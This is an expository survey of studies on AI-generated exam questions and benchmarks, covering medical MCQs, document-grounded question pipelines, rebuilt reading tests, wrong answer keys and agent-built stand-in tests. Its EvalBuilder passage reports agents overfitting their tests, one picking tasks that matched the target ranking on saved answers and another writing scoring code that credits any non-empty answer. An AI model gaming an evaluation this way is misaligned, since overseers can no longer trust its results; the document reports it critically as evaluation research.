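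For the Australian study *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026) gave Microsoft Copilot a one-sentence request for questions and corrected only spelling and grammar. Of the generated distractors, 47% were nonfunctioning, compared with 35% of those written by a consultant pediatrician. Three generated questions and none of the consultant's had negative discrimination on the study's main measure, meaning that low-scoring students did better on them than high-scoring students.

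The German study, *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026), found no significant differences between model-written and faculty-written questions in a regular university exam. With about 15 questions of each kind, only a large difference would have been significant. The researchers had dropped one faculty question because stronger students did worse on it, which makes the faculty average look better than it was. Neither set separated strong students from weak ones well.

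The AHEAD trial randomly assigned 258 first-year medical students to a 112-question mock exam written either by ChatGPT and checked by Google's Gemini, or by senior medical students. According to *Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, the human-written questions discriminated slightly better between stronger and weaker students, and the students found the two exams about equally clear, relevant and difficult.

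### Why the results differ

Neither better prompting nor human editing explains the pattern. Better prompting could account for the difference between Isley and colleagues, who used an elaborate loop, and Knight and colleagues, who used a single sentence, but PREPARE's questions also came from an elaborate workflow and still fell short. The Singapore questions had the most editing and came from a recent model, yet their correlation with test scores was the lowest in the table.

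Generated questions probably work better in some subjects than in others. A good distractor in medicine is a diagnosis or treatment that a half-trained doctor would seriously consider, and a model may fail to identify these. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025) gave 1,201 Polish fourth-graders a mixture of generated questions and questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. They flagged a question if it had at least one statistical fault, such as negative discrimination or extreme difficulty. In mathematics, they flagged 23 of 48 generated questions and 18 of 47 TIMSS questions. The gap was wider in science, where they flagged 32 of 48 generated questions and 19 of 48 TIMSS questions.

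The choice of human-written questions may matter even more. In the table of medical studies, the generated questions had an average correlation of 0.17 in both Australia and Germany. That was lower than the average for the consultant's questions in Australia (0.23) but about the same as for the faculty's in Germany (0.16). These figures also depend on the students and the rest of the exam, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, generated questions have tended to do best when compared with weak or poorly matched human-written questions, such as AP questions chosen by a model, and worse when compared with questions by a specialist or an international testing programme. No study has varied the prompt, the editing, the subject and the human-written questions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

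The generated questions were not consistently harder or easier than the human-written ones. They were harder in Singapore but significantly easier in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, which found no significant difference in discrimination. In the Polish study, 14 generated questions were too easy and 18 were too hard, while four of the TIMSS questions were too easy and one was too hard.

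### Why experts' approval is not enough

An expert can see that a question is clear and relevant and has the right answer marked. The appeal of a wrong option depends on what students misunderstand, and only their answers show whether it misleads the best of them. Exam developers therefore run pilots. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes these as collecting people's responses to find poor questions and measure properties such as difficulty.

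The Polish study comes close to a direct test of expert selection. Of its 96 generated questions, 32 were drawn from those a panel of experts had rated favourably, and the other 64 had only passed a basic check for correctness. Muszyński and colleagues flagged 18 of the 32 (56%) and 37 of the 64 (58%), so expert approval made almost no difference to the overall rate of faults. Three of the four generated questions with negative discrimination were among the 32. Expert selection did help with difficulty in science, where three of the 16 selected questions were too easy or too hard, compared with 15 of the other 32. The two groups came from somewhat different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expert selection.

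Student data also showed that some questions were too alike. Two generated questions both asked for the area of an 8 cm by 5 cm rectangle, and students' results on them were more closely related than general ability could explain. An expert reviewing each question separately could approve both, even though the second adds little to the first.

A pilot needs a fair number of students. With 73 test-takers, the standard error of a question's correlation with the test score is about 0.12, so a true correlation of 0.2 could easily be measured as near zero. With the roughly 250 per question that Muszyński and colleagues planned for, the standard error is about 0.06. A small pilot can still catch the worst questions, which accounted for much of the difference between the generated questions and the consultant's in Australia. The five most discriminating generated questions averaged 0.44, close to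 the consultant's 0.49, but the five least discriminating averaged −0.07, compared with the consultant's 0.11. Dropping those five generated questions would raise the generated average from 0.19 to about 0.26, though the gain would probably be smaller with new students because some of the low values were due to chance.

Generating spare questions to replace the dropped ones takes little time. In the AHEAD trial, a generated question took 4.2 minutes of work and a human-written one took 19.6, a saving of about 29 hours over the whole exam. Part of that time could go into running a pilot.

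## Factual questions written from documents

For the American college exams, o3-mini worked from syllabuses and past homework, so it had to supply most of the facts itself. A writer model with a source document can take the facts from the document. If its prompt contains the Harsay notice, it can ask about November sailings and give the correct answer without knowing anything else about the ferry. A test-taker that sees only the question has to know the timetable already.

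*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compares writing questions from documents to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Turning a paragraph into a question and answer key is much easier than answering the question from memory, so a model can write questions that it could not answer without the paragraph. In principle, it can test models stronger than itself.

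That makes factual questions the most favourable case for replacing human writers. The advantage disappears when the test-taker also reads the document, as in the CondaQA and DROP tests that Gill and colleagues remade. It is also mostly limited to the answer key, since a model can read a document correctly and still write a trivial or unclear question about it.

### From a document to a test

Majurski and Matuszek's pipeline converts the document to plain text and splits it by section. Splitting spreads the questions across the text, though current models could read most documents whole. The writer model then lists the topics in each section that would make good, difficult questions. From the ferry notice, it might pick the winter timetable and the length of the summer season.

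For each topic, the model receives the section again and writes one question, its answer key and a justification of the key. The justification is meant to make wrong keys less likely, and the test-taker never sees it. A survey of robotic prosthetic hands, split into about 30 sections averaging 7.7 topics each, produced 210 questions.

Each question also has to make sense without the document. "How many times does the ferry sail in November?" doesn't identify the ferry, so the prompt requires the writer to include whatever context the test-taker needs. One question from a passage on an eighteenth-century war asks when French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg. For context, it includes the facts that Louisbourg is on Cape Breton Island and that its defence secured the approaches to Quebec.

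In the study, another model call then scored each question on whether it was clear, whether the source text supported it and whether its answer key was correct. The researchers used these scores to compare writer models. They suggest that a future version could use a checking model to catch bad questions as the writer model produces them.

### The comparison on twelve datasets

Majurski and Matuszek tested the pipeline on twelve existing datasets that pair each question with a passage for answering it, including SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical abstracts). They drew 100 passages from each dataset and had 13 models from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Qwen write new questions about them. They also pooled the questions from five of the models into one test. A run with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model used to write questions, cost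 about $16 on average, split about evenly between writing the questions and testing models on them.

The table shows the pooled test and five of the individual writers. "Order" is Spearman's rho between the models' rankings on the generated and human-written questions, and "scores" is Pearson's r between the models' accuracies on the two sets.

| Writer model | Order, multiple choice | Order, free-form | Scores, multiple choice |
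|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of five | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The pool's agreement is 0.91 when each test-taker's scores are averaged over all twelve datasets, and 0.74 when its score on each dataset is used separately. The 0.91 is therefore evidence that the generated questions can rank models on general factual knowledge, but weaker evidence about any one dataset.

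The rank correlations are consistent with a sample of 13 test-takers, apparently the same 13 models that wrote the questions. With a sample that small, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. The models also ranged from ones with three or four billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and such a wide range makes high rank correlations easier to get.

Majurski and Matuszek say that none of their findings change with the question format, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. For the pooled test, the rank correlation was 0.91 with multiple choice and 0.61 with free-form answers (95% interval about 0.07 to 0.87). The drop could partly be due to chance, but 0.91 is not a safe estimate for a free-form test.

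A stronger model does not necessarily write a better test, either. GPT-4.1 did worse than Gemma 3 27B on all three measures, and its questions were less varied than most. GPT-4.1 mini's multiple-choice questions were so easy that every test-taker scored near 100%. The likely reason is that generated questions were usually longer than the human-written ones, and the longest tended to be the easiest, perhaps because the extra detail helps a model recall the answer. In the Louisbourg question, for example, someone who has forgotten the year of the defence gets several reminders of the campaign around it.

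Llama 4 Maverick came out ahead of the pool, but part of its lead is probably luck, since it was the best of 13 writers on a single comparison. Gemma 3 27B was much better for free-form questions. Whichever model a user chooses needs a fresh check on human-written questions from their own field.

### How much of the comparison was human

The human-written questions in this comparison were no longer entirely human-written. Many had made sense only alongside their passage, such as one about what day "the game" was played, so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the questions from 11 of the 12 datasets to stand alone. It also wrote incorrect answer options for the datasets that had no multiple-choice options. The twelfth dataset, SecQA, needed neither change, but its creators had made it partly with a language model.

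This probably makes the two versions agree more than they otherwise would. In the exams taken by people, weak distractors accounted for many of the faults in generated questions. Here, models wrote nearly all the distractors on both sides, so the comparison could hardly show whether people write better ones. Rewriting the questions with Gemma 3 27B or o4-mini instead of Maverick made little difference to the results, so they are probably not due to something peculiar to Maverick, but they could still reflect a tendency that all three models share.

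The evidence on answer keys for the twelve datasets also came from a model, Maverick, which scored them from 1 to 10. Keys written by all but the smaller models averaged above 9.5. However, Maverick had written some of the keys, and a judge that misreads a passage in the same way as the model that wrote the key will approve a wrong answer.

For a later test, the researchers checked 120 questions by hand and found 111 with completely accurate question and key. That is an error rate of 7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%, so even a perfect test-taker would be unlikely to score much above 92%. Two of the faulty questions show what goes wrong:

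- One asked about the protective films on the Statue of Liberty and on stainless steel "based on the descriptions provided", which the test-taker would never see.
- Another asked for an equation with a certain property, but the key gave only one of many correct equations.

The source text fully supported only 104 of the 120. In physics it fully supported 14 of 20, and most of the other six fell short because the writer model had added correct facts from its own knowledge. These additions did little harm here, but they make the answer key only as reliable as the model's memory, which removes the advantage of having a document. On the twelve datasets, o4-mini often expanded on the passage in this way, while phi-4 tended to invent irrelevant content.

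For *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), two people checked 110 questions meant for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. They found 98.2% of the answer keys acceptable, but that meant a rating of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, which is more lenient than "completely accurate", and the two people agreed only moderately. When they checked the detailed categories of 60 questions, agreement was 28.6%, against 12.5% by chance. A question can therefore have a correct key and still not test what it is labeled as testing, which makes scores for narrow categories unreliable.

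Some developers instead defend generated questions by showing that they resemble human-written ones. *DocScope* (2026), a test of long-document understanding, compares its generated questions with expert-written ones from another benchmark. A model turned each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the averages of the two sets had a similarity of 0.935. This is reasonable evidence that the two sets have similar content, but not that models would receive similar scores or rankings on both.

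### Rebuilding academic tests

Another limitation is that most of the twelve datasets contain simple questions about short passages. To test a harder benchmark, Majurski and Matuszek used gpt-oss-120b to rebuild six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free online textbooks. It was not among the 13 models tested, so no model had the advantage of answering its own questions. The models' scores on the rebuilt questions had a correlation of 0.78 with their scores on the originals, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.83.

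The researchers call this agreement surprising because the textbooks and MMLU-Pro cover different topics, but 0.83 is still modest for a replacement. Sha and Zhao found an average rank correlation of 0.95 between MMLU-Pro's own subjects, so its biology and physics rankings would probably correlate more strongly than 0.83. The comparison is inexact because the samples of models differ, and the question formats may differ too. The published examples of the generated questions ask for free-form explanations, while MMLU-Pro is multiple choice.

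The *YourBench* reconstruction of MMLU ranked its eight models in the same order as the original by average score, but the rank correlation was only 0.30 across the separate results for each model and subject. Average scores were lower than on MMLU, but most models scored higher on the generated questions than on the originals in virology, nutrition and anatomy. Some of the printed averages don't match the subject scores beside them, which is a reason for caution about the matching order.

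A later version of *YourBench* rebuilt MMLU-Pro and tested 86 models, with Pearson correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. It cost at most $15 per model, or about $1,300 in total. Testing 86 models gives much stronger evidence than testing eight, but the 86 ranged from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters, which probably inflates the correlations. A general-purpose question generator in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* had a correlation of 0.97 on 21 models.

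### Generated documents

Some organisations have no suitable documents, or can't release them, so they generate the documents too. This removes part of the original advantage, because the facts no longer come from human-written text.

In *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), 25 models wrote 62,899 documents to test systems that sort texts for libraries. For most of the newer documents, the model had to follow a specification of subject, genre, audience and other properties, which then served as the answer key. If a model was told to write about agriculture, "agriculture" counts as the correct subject for that document.

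Bommarito compared the subject test with two collections of human-written text, one of passages from Project Gutenberg books and one of catalogue records from American university libraries. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every subject equal weight, a simple word-counting classifier trained on SHELF documents scored 0.88 on other SHELF documents but 0.32 on the book passages and 0.41 on the records. The SHELF score would therefore be a poor guide to how well the classifier would work on a library's own books.

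Generated text is only part of the explanation, since a classifier trained on the book passages scored just 0.21 on the catalogue records. SHELF was also an easier test in itself. In the first 200 words, 19% of its documents contained the name of their own subject, compared with 6% of the book passages. Deleting words that gave away the labels lowered scores by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 on the passages but hardly changed the order of the models, which suggests that these words helped all of them to a similar extent.

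The rankings carried over much better than the scores. Across 24 models that convert text into numbers for sorting and searching, the rank correlation with SHELF was 0.87 for the book passages (95% interval 0.61 to 0.98) and 0.77 for the catalogue records (0.43 to 0.96). The two human-written collections correlated at 0.96 with each other, so SHELF may predict the rankings on either one somewhat less well than the other does, although the intervals overlap. Without the three weakest models, the correlation with the catalogue records fell to 0.66 (0.22 to 0.93). Bommarito also set a pass mark in advance for three other tests of subject, and all three met it. However, those tests reuse the same documents and labels, and neither human-written collection can be used to check SHELF's tests of genre or audience.

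### Twenty-seven real conflicts

A RAG system should point out when the documents it retrieves contradict each other, instead of silently picking one. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real documents and real users' queries from Chinese companies. The researchers found only 27 such conflicts, so they generated another 282 and compared how 13 models did on the found and generated conflicts.

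| Measure | Natural conflicts | Generated conflicts | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the conflict | 36.0% | 32.2% | 0.12 |
| Followed every instruction | 16.0% | 15.6% | 0.83 |
| Claims supported by the documents | 82.7% | 68.4% | below 0.001 |

Miao and colleagues conclude that the generated conflicts replicate the difficulty of real ones on the first two measures. The data are compatible with that but don't establish it. A p-value of 0.12 means that if both kinds were equally hard, a difference at least this large would still appear 12% of the time. Chance could explain the difference, but the generated conflicts could also really be harder, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

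Twenty-seven conflicts is a very small sample. For a model that recognises about a third of conflicts, the difference between its two rates has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The study's significance test treats the 13 models as the sample, so it does not account for how much the results might vary with a different set of 27 conflicts.

An equivalence test is the right way to show similarity. The tester decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then shows that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. Miao and colleagues ran one with a margin of 20 points in either direction. But models followed every instruction in only 16% of the natural conflicts, so the generated conflicts could have passed the test even if every model had failed on all of them. With a margin of 10 points, showing equivalence for a single model would take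 about 126 natural conflicts alongside the 282 generated ones, even if the model's observed rates on the two sets were identical.

But the third measure, the share of the models' claims that the documents supported, was much lower on the generated conflicts than on the natural ones, so something about the generated conflicts affects the answers. The benchmark also includes missing information, but it has only 12 natural cases of that problem, compared with 215 generated ones.

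### What fresh questions guarantee

Developers of generated tests often say that new questions avoid the leaks that affect old benchmarks. Leaks can matter a good deal. Bommarito cites GSM1k, a set of new problems people wrote to match GSM8K, on which accuracy was up to eight points lower than on GSM8K. A question written after a model's training cutoff can't appear word for word in its training data, as long as the developer stated the cutoff correctly and hasn't trained the model further since.

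The guarantee doesn't cover a question that only looks new. The writer model may have seen MMLU in training, and might closely paraphrase an MMLU question when it reads a Wikipedia page on the same topic. The usual check for leaks searches for shared runs of words, so it would miss the paraphrase. Bommarito cites research in which this kind of check also failed to catch models trained on reworded test questions.

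An old source document is less of a problem for a factual test, because the test is meant to measure what a model has learned from such documents. A model gains an unfair advantage when it has already seen the question and its answer. New questions about old documents are therefore often the right way to measure knowledge.

New documents make the test harder to interpret. *YourBench* comes with a collection of documents published after 1 March 2025, and Majurski and Matuszek tried their pipeline on the US government's AI Action Plan from July 2025. A model trained before the plan was published can only infer what it probably says, so its score measures background knowledge and good guessing. If the tester gives the model the plan to read, the test measures reading comprehension, and the model that wrote the questions loses the advantage of being the only one with the document.

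In the trials on recent documents, two Gemma models ranked above all the others, including GPT-4.1, on free-form questions, but only in the middle on multiple choice. Their high free-form ranking may reflect a real strength or a side effect of the generated questions. There were no human-written questions about those documents to check this against, and new documents rarely have any.

The protection also ends once the questions are public. All 24 models in *SHELF*'s rankings came out before its first documents, which date from November 2025, but four newer models that Bommarito tested separately may have trained on those documents. The system can generate another set, but the new documents will have the same model-written style, and Bommarito notes that some search models favour such text over human writing. Keeping each set private until everyone has taken the test, and then retiring it,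 prevents most leaks. Successive sets can differ in difficulty, though, so some models have to take both the old and the new set; otherwise, higher scores on an easier set could be mistaken for progress.

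## Reasoning problems and agent tasks

In a reading-comprehension test, the writer model and the test-taker both have the passage, so the difficulty has to come from the question itself, as it does in mathematics problems, programming tasks and agent tasks. The writer model has to invent a question or task that strong models get wrong, and the answer key still has to be right.

### Rebuilding two reading tests

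Gill and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind when they rebuilt CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA, which tests negation, includes a passage explaining that adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars. A crowdworker asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee. DROP tests arithmetic, and a crowdworker asked of a passage about an American football game how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first.

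GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions about Wikipedia passages from the original tests. One researcher judged 16 questions for each version of the prompt and a larger sample for the final version.

| Version of the prompt | CondaQA, valid | DROP, valid |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' instructions | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| New prompt | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| First filters | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| More filters | 81.2% | 43.8% |
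| Examples of reasoning types | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Filter for outside knowledge | not tried | 100% |
| Final version, larger sample | 72.8% | 88.7% |

The crowdworkers' instructions did fairly well on DROP, unlike on CondaQA, and the first new prompt did worse than those instructions. Much of the later improvement came from filters. Rejecting questions that restated the negation helped on CondaQA, and rejecting questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport, helped on DROP. The lower figures in the larger samples are unsurprising, because if 13 of 16 questions in a small sample are valid, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 93%.

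The model also made small edits to passages and questions to test whether a test-taker's answer changes when it should. It succeeded 98.2% of the time when reversing a negation, but only 65% of the time when adding a reasoning step to a DROP question.

Validity also depended on who judged it. In the study of researchers' preferences, participants accepted 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions as valid, while the member of the research team accepted 77.4% of the same questions. Participants accepted even fewer of the human-written questions, 58.1%. They preferred the generated questions very slightly, by 11 wins to 10 losses on CondaQA and eight wins to six losses on DROP, with the rest tied. For edits that added a reasoning step, they preferred the human-written version.

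Human checking cost $2,000, of which $1,744 went to answers and $256 to the preference study. Three answers to a question cost about $4.20. The total excludes the time of the researcher who judged 421 questions and 926 edits.

### What happened to the scores

Five models took both versions. CondaQA's main score is accuracy, and DROP's measures how many words the answer shares with the key.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
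|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, the models rank in the same order on both versions, so the rank correlation is 1. If the two versions were unrelated, this would happen by chance one time in 120. On CondaQA, the rank correlation is −0.3. GPT-4o moves from last to first, and Llama drops from first to third.

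The CondaQA result is much weaker than it looks because GPT-4o seems to have been scored on a smaller set of questions, which makes its position in either ranking hard to interpret. The appendix lists 59 generated questions for this measure, but no number of correct answers out of 59 gives GPT-4o's score of 84.1%. That score matches 37 out of 44, and its score on the human-written questions matches 30 out of 43. Most of the other scores match 58 or 59 questions.

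Gill and colleagues also reran CondaQA with a separate chat for each passage and question. The rank correlation was still negative, at about −0.34, but for a different reason. Qwen went from last on the human-written questions to first on the generated ones, while GPT-4o went from second to tied for second. The five scores on the generated version ranged only from 79.7% to 83.1%, or 47 to 49 correct answers out of 59, whereas the best and worst models were ten questions apart on the human-written version.

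The generated CondaQA probably barely distinguished these models. There is little evidence that it would consistently rank them in the wrong order. Either problem would make the ranking a poor guide for a buyer, but a larger set of questions might fix the first.

Scores were about 21 points higher on the generated DROP than on the human-written sample, but that sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the sample and 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. The sample contained only questions that other researchers had chosen to edit by adding a reasoning step, and they may have chosen hard ones. Gill and colleagues ruled out a bug and found that the share of numerical answers alone couldn't explain the gap.

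On CondaQA, the average gap was 7 points in the main run and 9 in the second. Chance could produce a gap of that size with so few questions. The researchers also removed generated questions on which people disagreed, but didn't apply that filter to the human-written ones. Together, the two tests make it likely that the generated questions were easier, but they don't establish by how much.

### Why a valid question can be too easy

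A DROP question must require reasoning over the passage, but the specification doesn't set how much. For the football passage, GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. The passage describes his last touchdown as "his second of the game", so a reader barely has to count. The crowdworker's question about the first and last touchdowns requires finding both in a long account of the game and subtracting one distance from the other.

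Sometimes the model's question takes more arithmetic than the person's. For another game, the crowdworker's question was about the longest field goal, while the model's was about the total distance of one kicker's field goals.

DROP's crowdworkers also had to write questions that an older question-answering model, BiDAF, could not answer correctly. Gill and colleagues did not apply this condition to the generated questions because writing questions to make a particular model fail can make them unnatural. Part of the difference may therefore come from this rule.

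The filters may also have made the questions easier. Each filter was another model call, which gave a question too subtle for the model another chance to be rejected. Gill and colleagues suggest that their step-by-step prompts may have made the questions more valid and less difficult, but they didn't test this.

A question's length does not reliably indicate its difficulty. Human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and generated ones averaged 18, whereas the longest questions in Majurski and Matuszek's comparison tended to be the easiest.

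### Searching for hard questions

A natural remedy is to generate many questions, test models on them and keep looking wherever the models do badly. *AutoBencher* (2024) searches for topics that are difficult and that separate models from each other. Most of its datasets were harder and separated models better than individual MMLU subjects. It also had people write about 50 challenging questions on a given topic, such as Fordism, to see whether the patterns still held. This is a good check, since a topic might look hard only because the model that wrote the questions wrote bad ones.

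Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) made the search for hard topics more efficient in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*. Their program can only estimate a topic's difficulty by producing questions on it and testing a model on them. It usually samples from the topic that has looked hardest so far, and occasionally tries another in case the early results were misleading. It found the hardest topics after exploring 6% of the possibilities. The difficulty carried over to other models and languages, so it wasn't specific to the model used in the search.

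Asking directly for harder problems can also work, at least when the originals are easy. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write variations on Python problems from MBPP, a basic benchmark. The model also wrote a solution and test cases, ran them, and revised them until the solution passed. When the researchers asked only for harder variations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 71% on the originals to 57%. The gap between o4-mini and the weakest model tested, which has three billion parameters, grew from 18 points to 38.

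When the original problems were difficult, the same method produced easier ones. On problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 31% of the originals and 42% of the generated ones. This is probably because GPT-4o had to solve each generated problem before it was included in the test. Running code helps keep wrong answers out of the answer key, but here it also removed problems that were too hard for GPT-4o, the model that wrote them.

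*AutoSciBench* searches for hard tasks one at a time. An agent builds a scientific data-analysis task, and three copies of the same model try to solve it. If any of them succeeds, the agent revises the task, for up to ten rounds. In one case it added sequencing errors to genetic data, so that counting distinct sequences no longer gave the right answer, and all three solvers missed the errors.

Ten models then took the finished tests. In computational biology, their average accuracy was 79.8% on the human-written benchmark, 57.4% on tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 and 74.1% on tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol. The large drop that the study emphasizes occurred only on the tasks by Opus. Depending on the field, a task cost an average of $22 to $58 from Opus and $110 to $114 from Sol, which is more than the hourly pay of the experts who wrote GPQA.

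Refining a test against one model also puts that model at a disadvantage. In materials science, Opus 4.8 scored 62% on its own tasks and 88% on Sol's. Sol scored 75% on its own tasks and 85% on Opus's, although Sol's were easier for the ten models on average. Self-bias usually runs the other way, in favor of the model that wrote the test. A test refined in this way can't be used to compare its writer fairly with other models.

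### The questions that models fail are often wrong

A search for questions that a model fails also turns up questions with wrong answer keys, because the model's correct answers to them are marked wrong. Suppose a generated test has 1,000 questions, 5% of the keys are wrong, and a model solves 90% of the questions with correct keys. It gets 95 of those 950 questions wrong. It also loses the mark on nearly all of the 50 questions with wrong keys, so about a third of its roughly 145 apparent failures are errors in the test.

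In general, if e is the share of wrong keys and p is the model's accuracy when the key is right, the share of apparent failures with a wrong key is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

This assumes that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| Model's accuracy on correctly keyed questions | 2% of keys wrong | 5% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 15% | 27% |
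| 90% | 17% | 34% | 53% |
| 95% | 29% | 51% | 69% |
| 99% | 67% | 84% | 92% |

Wrong answer keys do more harm as models improve. An error rate that matters little in an ordinary test can ruin a test that keeps only the questions models fail. Requiring several models to fail each question doesn't solve this. If 5% of all keys are wrong, every model is marked wrong on those questions, and every model also fails 3% of the correctly keyed ones, then 64% of the questions kept have wrong keys. A strong model will then score badly because its correct answers are marked wrong, while a model that makes the same mistakes as the key will gain points.

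This happens with human-written labels too. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that an image-recognition model could not classify even after zooming in on many parts of them. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 32% of the ImageNet-Hard images that came from the older ImageNet collection have no correct label among the accepted answers.

*FORT-Searcher* (2026) generates search tasks for training agents and tries each draft on a solver. Of the questions accepted without changes, 94% had a unique answer, compared with 72% of the drafts that the solver had failed. Revision raised the second figure to 90%, so it repaired many of the faulty drafts.

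*RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations to test how well model judges can spot flaws. A manual check of 120 pairs found few errors overall, but the errors and ambiguous cases were concentrated among the hardest pairs, so the paper removed those. This is a reasonable compromise if nobody can check the pairs individually, but it discards some of the questions that are most useful for separating good judges.

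Automatic checks can introduce errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used models' answers to flag suspicious questions and then inspected them. The most common problem was an automatic rule that credited one answer when another was better. For example, one benchmark paired a short answer with a detailed one containing a planted error, but the short answer was sometimes so brief that it was still worse.

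Hand-checking the apparent failures is a much better use of people's time than checking a random sample. In the 1,000-question example, a person who reviews the 145 failures will see nearly all of the wrong keys. But the tester has to do this for every model, because correcting only the questions that one model failed would raise that model's score and leave errors that lower the others' scores.

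*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) limits human work further by asking people to settle only disputes. Models write mathematics questions for each other, and a question counts only if its writer can answer it correctly. In the main experiment, people ruled on 61 disputed claims, while 1,897 pairings passed the validity check. This should work well when models disagree about wrong answers, but if they all make the same mistake, no dispute reaches a person. The method also needs capable question writers, and GPT-3.5 produced a valid question in only eight of 44 areas of mathematics.

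Later models can also help check the answer keys. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for *AutoSciBench* in both computational biology and materials science. Unless Astra repeats Sol's mistakes, no more than about 4% of those keys can be wrong. Astra scored 81% on Opus's computational biology tasks, and its failures there could come from hard questions, wrong keys or both.

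### Agents that build cheap stand-ins

Testing an agent on long tasks can take many hours and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a cheap test that ranked agents in the same order would be useful. *EvalBuilder* gave five models up to 16 hours each to build such a test for SWE-bench Verified and another for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The builders received the scores and work records of seven models. They could write tasks, try them on those models, and change the tasks and the scoring code.

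The table gives the pairwise accuracy of each finished test, for which chance is about 0.5.

| Builder | Terminal-Bench, all pairs | Terminal-Bench, pairs with a new model | SWE-bench, all pairs | SWE-bench, pairs with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
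| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The best of the ten results, 0.69, is too weak for choosing between models, and with only ten models to rank, a single test could reach it by luck. The average over all ten tests was 0.53, or 0.51 for pairs that included a new model. Each builder made only one test for each benchmark, so the differences between builders may be mostly noise.

The work records show that Claude Opus 4.7 found all seven models got full marks on 42 of the 50 tasks in its first stand-in for SWE-bench. It made the tasks harder and corrected some faulty answer keys, and the test eventually ordered 80% of the model pairs correctly. When *EvalBuilder* collected new answers from the same seven models, that share fell to 50%.

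DeepSeek-V4-Flash overfitted more directly. It picked nine tasks whose scores happened to match the SWE-bench ranking, then added 31 tasks on which every model scored the same. A later 50-task version ordered 90% of the original pairs correctly on the saved answers but 55% on fresh ones.

GPT-5.4's substitute for Terminal-Bench had a simpler fault. Its scoring code had rules for only six tasks and gave 0.1 to any non-empty answer on the others. One task without rules asked for a program that merges overlapping intervals. It had a sensible reference answer, but all ten models scored 0.1. An expert who read only the questions and reference answers would have missed the problem.

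These results may understate what generated tests can do, because SWE-bench Verified is itself flawed. Models had seen some of its solutions in training, and OpenAI found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A generated test's results could therefore differ from SWE-bench Verified's and still be correct. But the builders also did poorly on Terminal-Bench, and their own tests have clear faults.

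The stand-ins also replaced long agent tasks with prompts that a model could answer directly, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody gave human test designers the same 16 hours for comparison. The study also did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra as builders, though both scored well above their predecessors on *AutoSciBench*. Newer models may build better tests, but those tests would need the same check with fresh answers and new models.

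### High ratings from model judges

Checking a test against human-written questions takes work, so some developers ask models to rate the generated questions instead. *AutoSciBench* had Opus 4.8 and Sol, the same models that wrote the generated tasks, rate tasks from 1 to 5 for how checkable, useful and suitable for agents they were. In computational biology, the human-written tasks averaged 3.18, those by Opus 3.93 and those by Sol 4.28. The raters saw the question and data but not the answer key, so the ratings can't show that the keys are correct.

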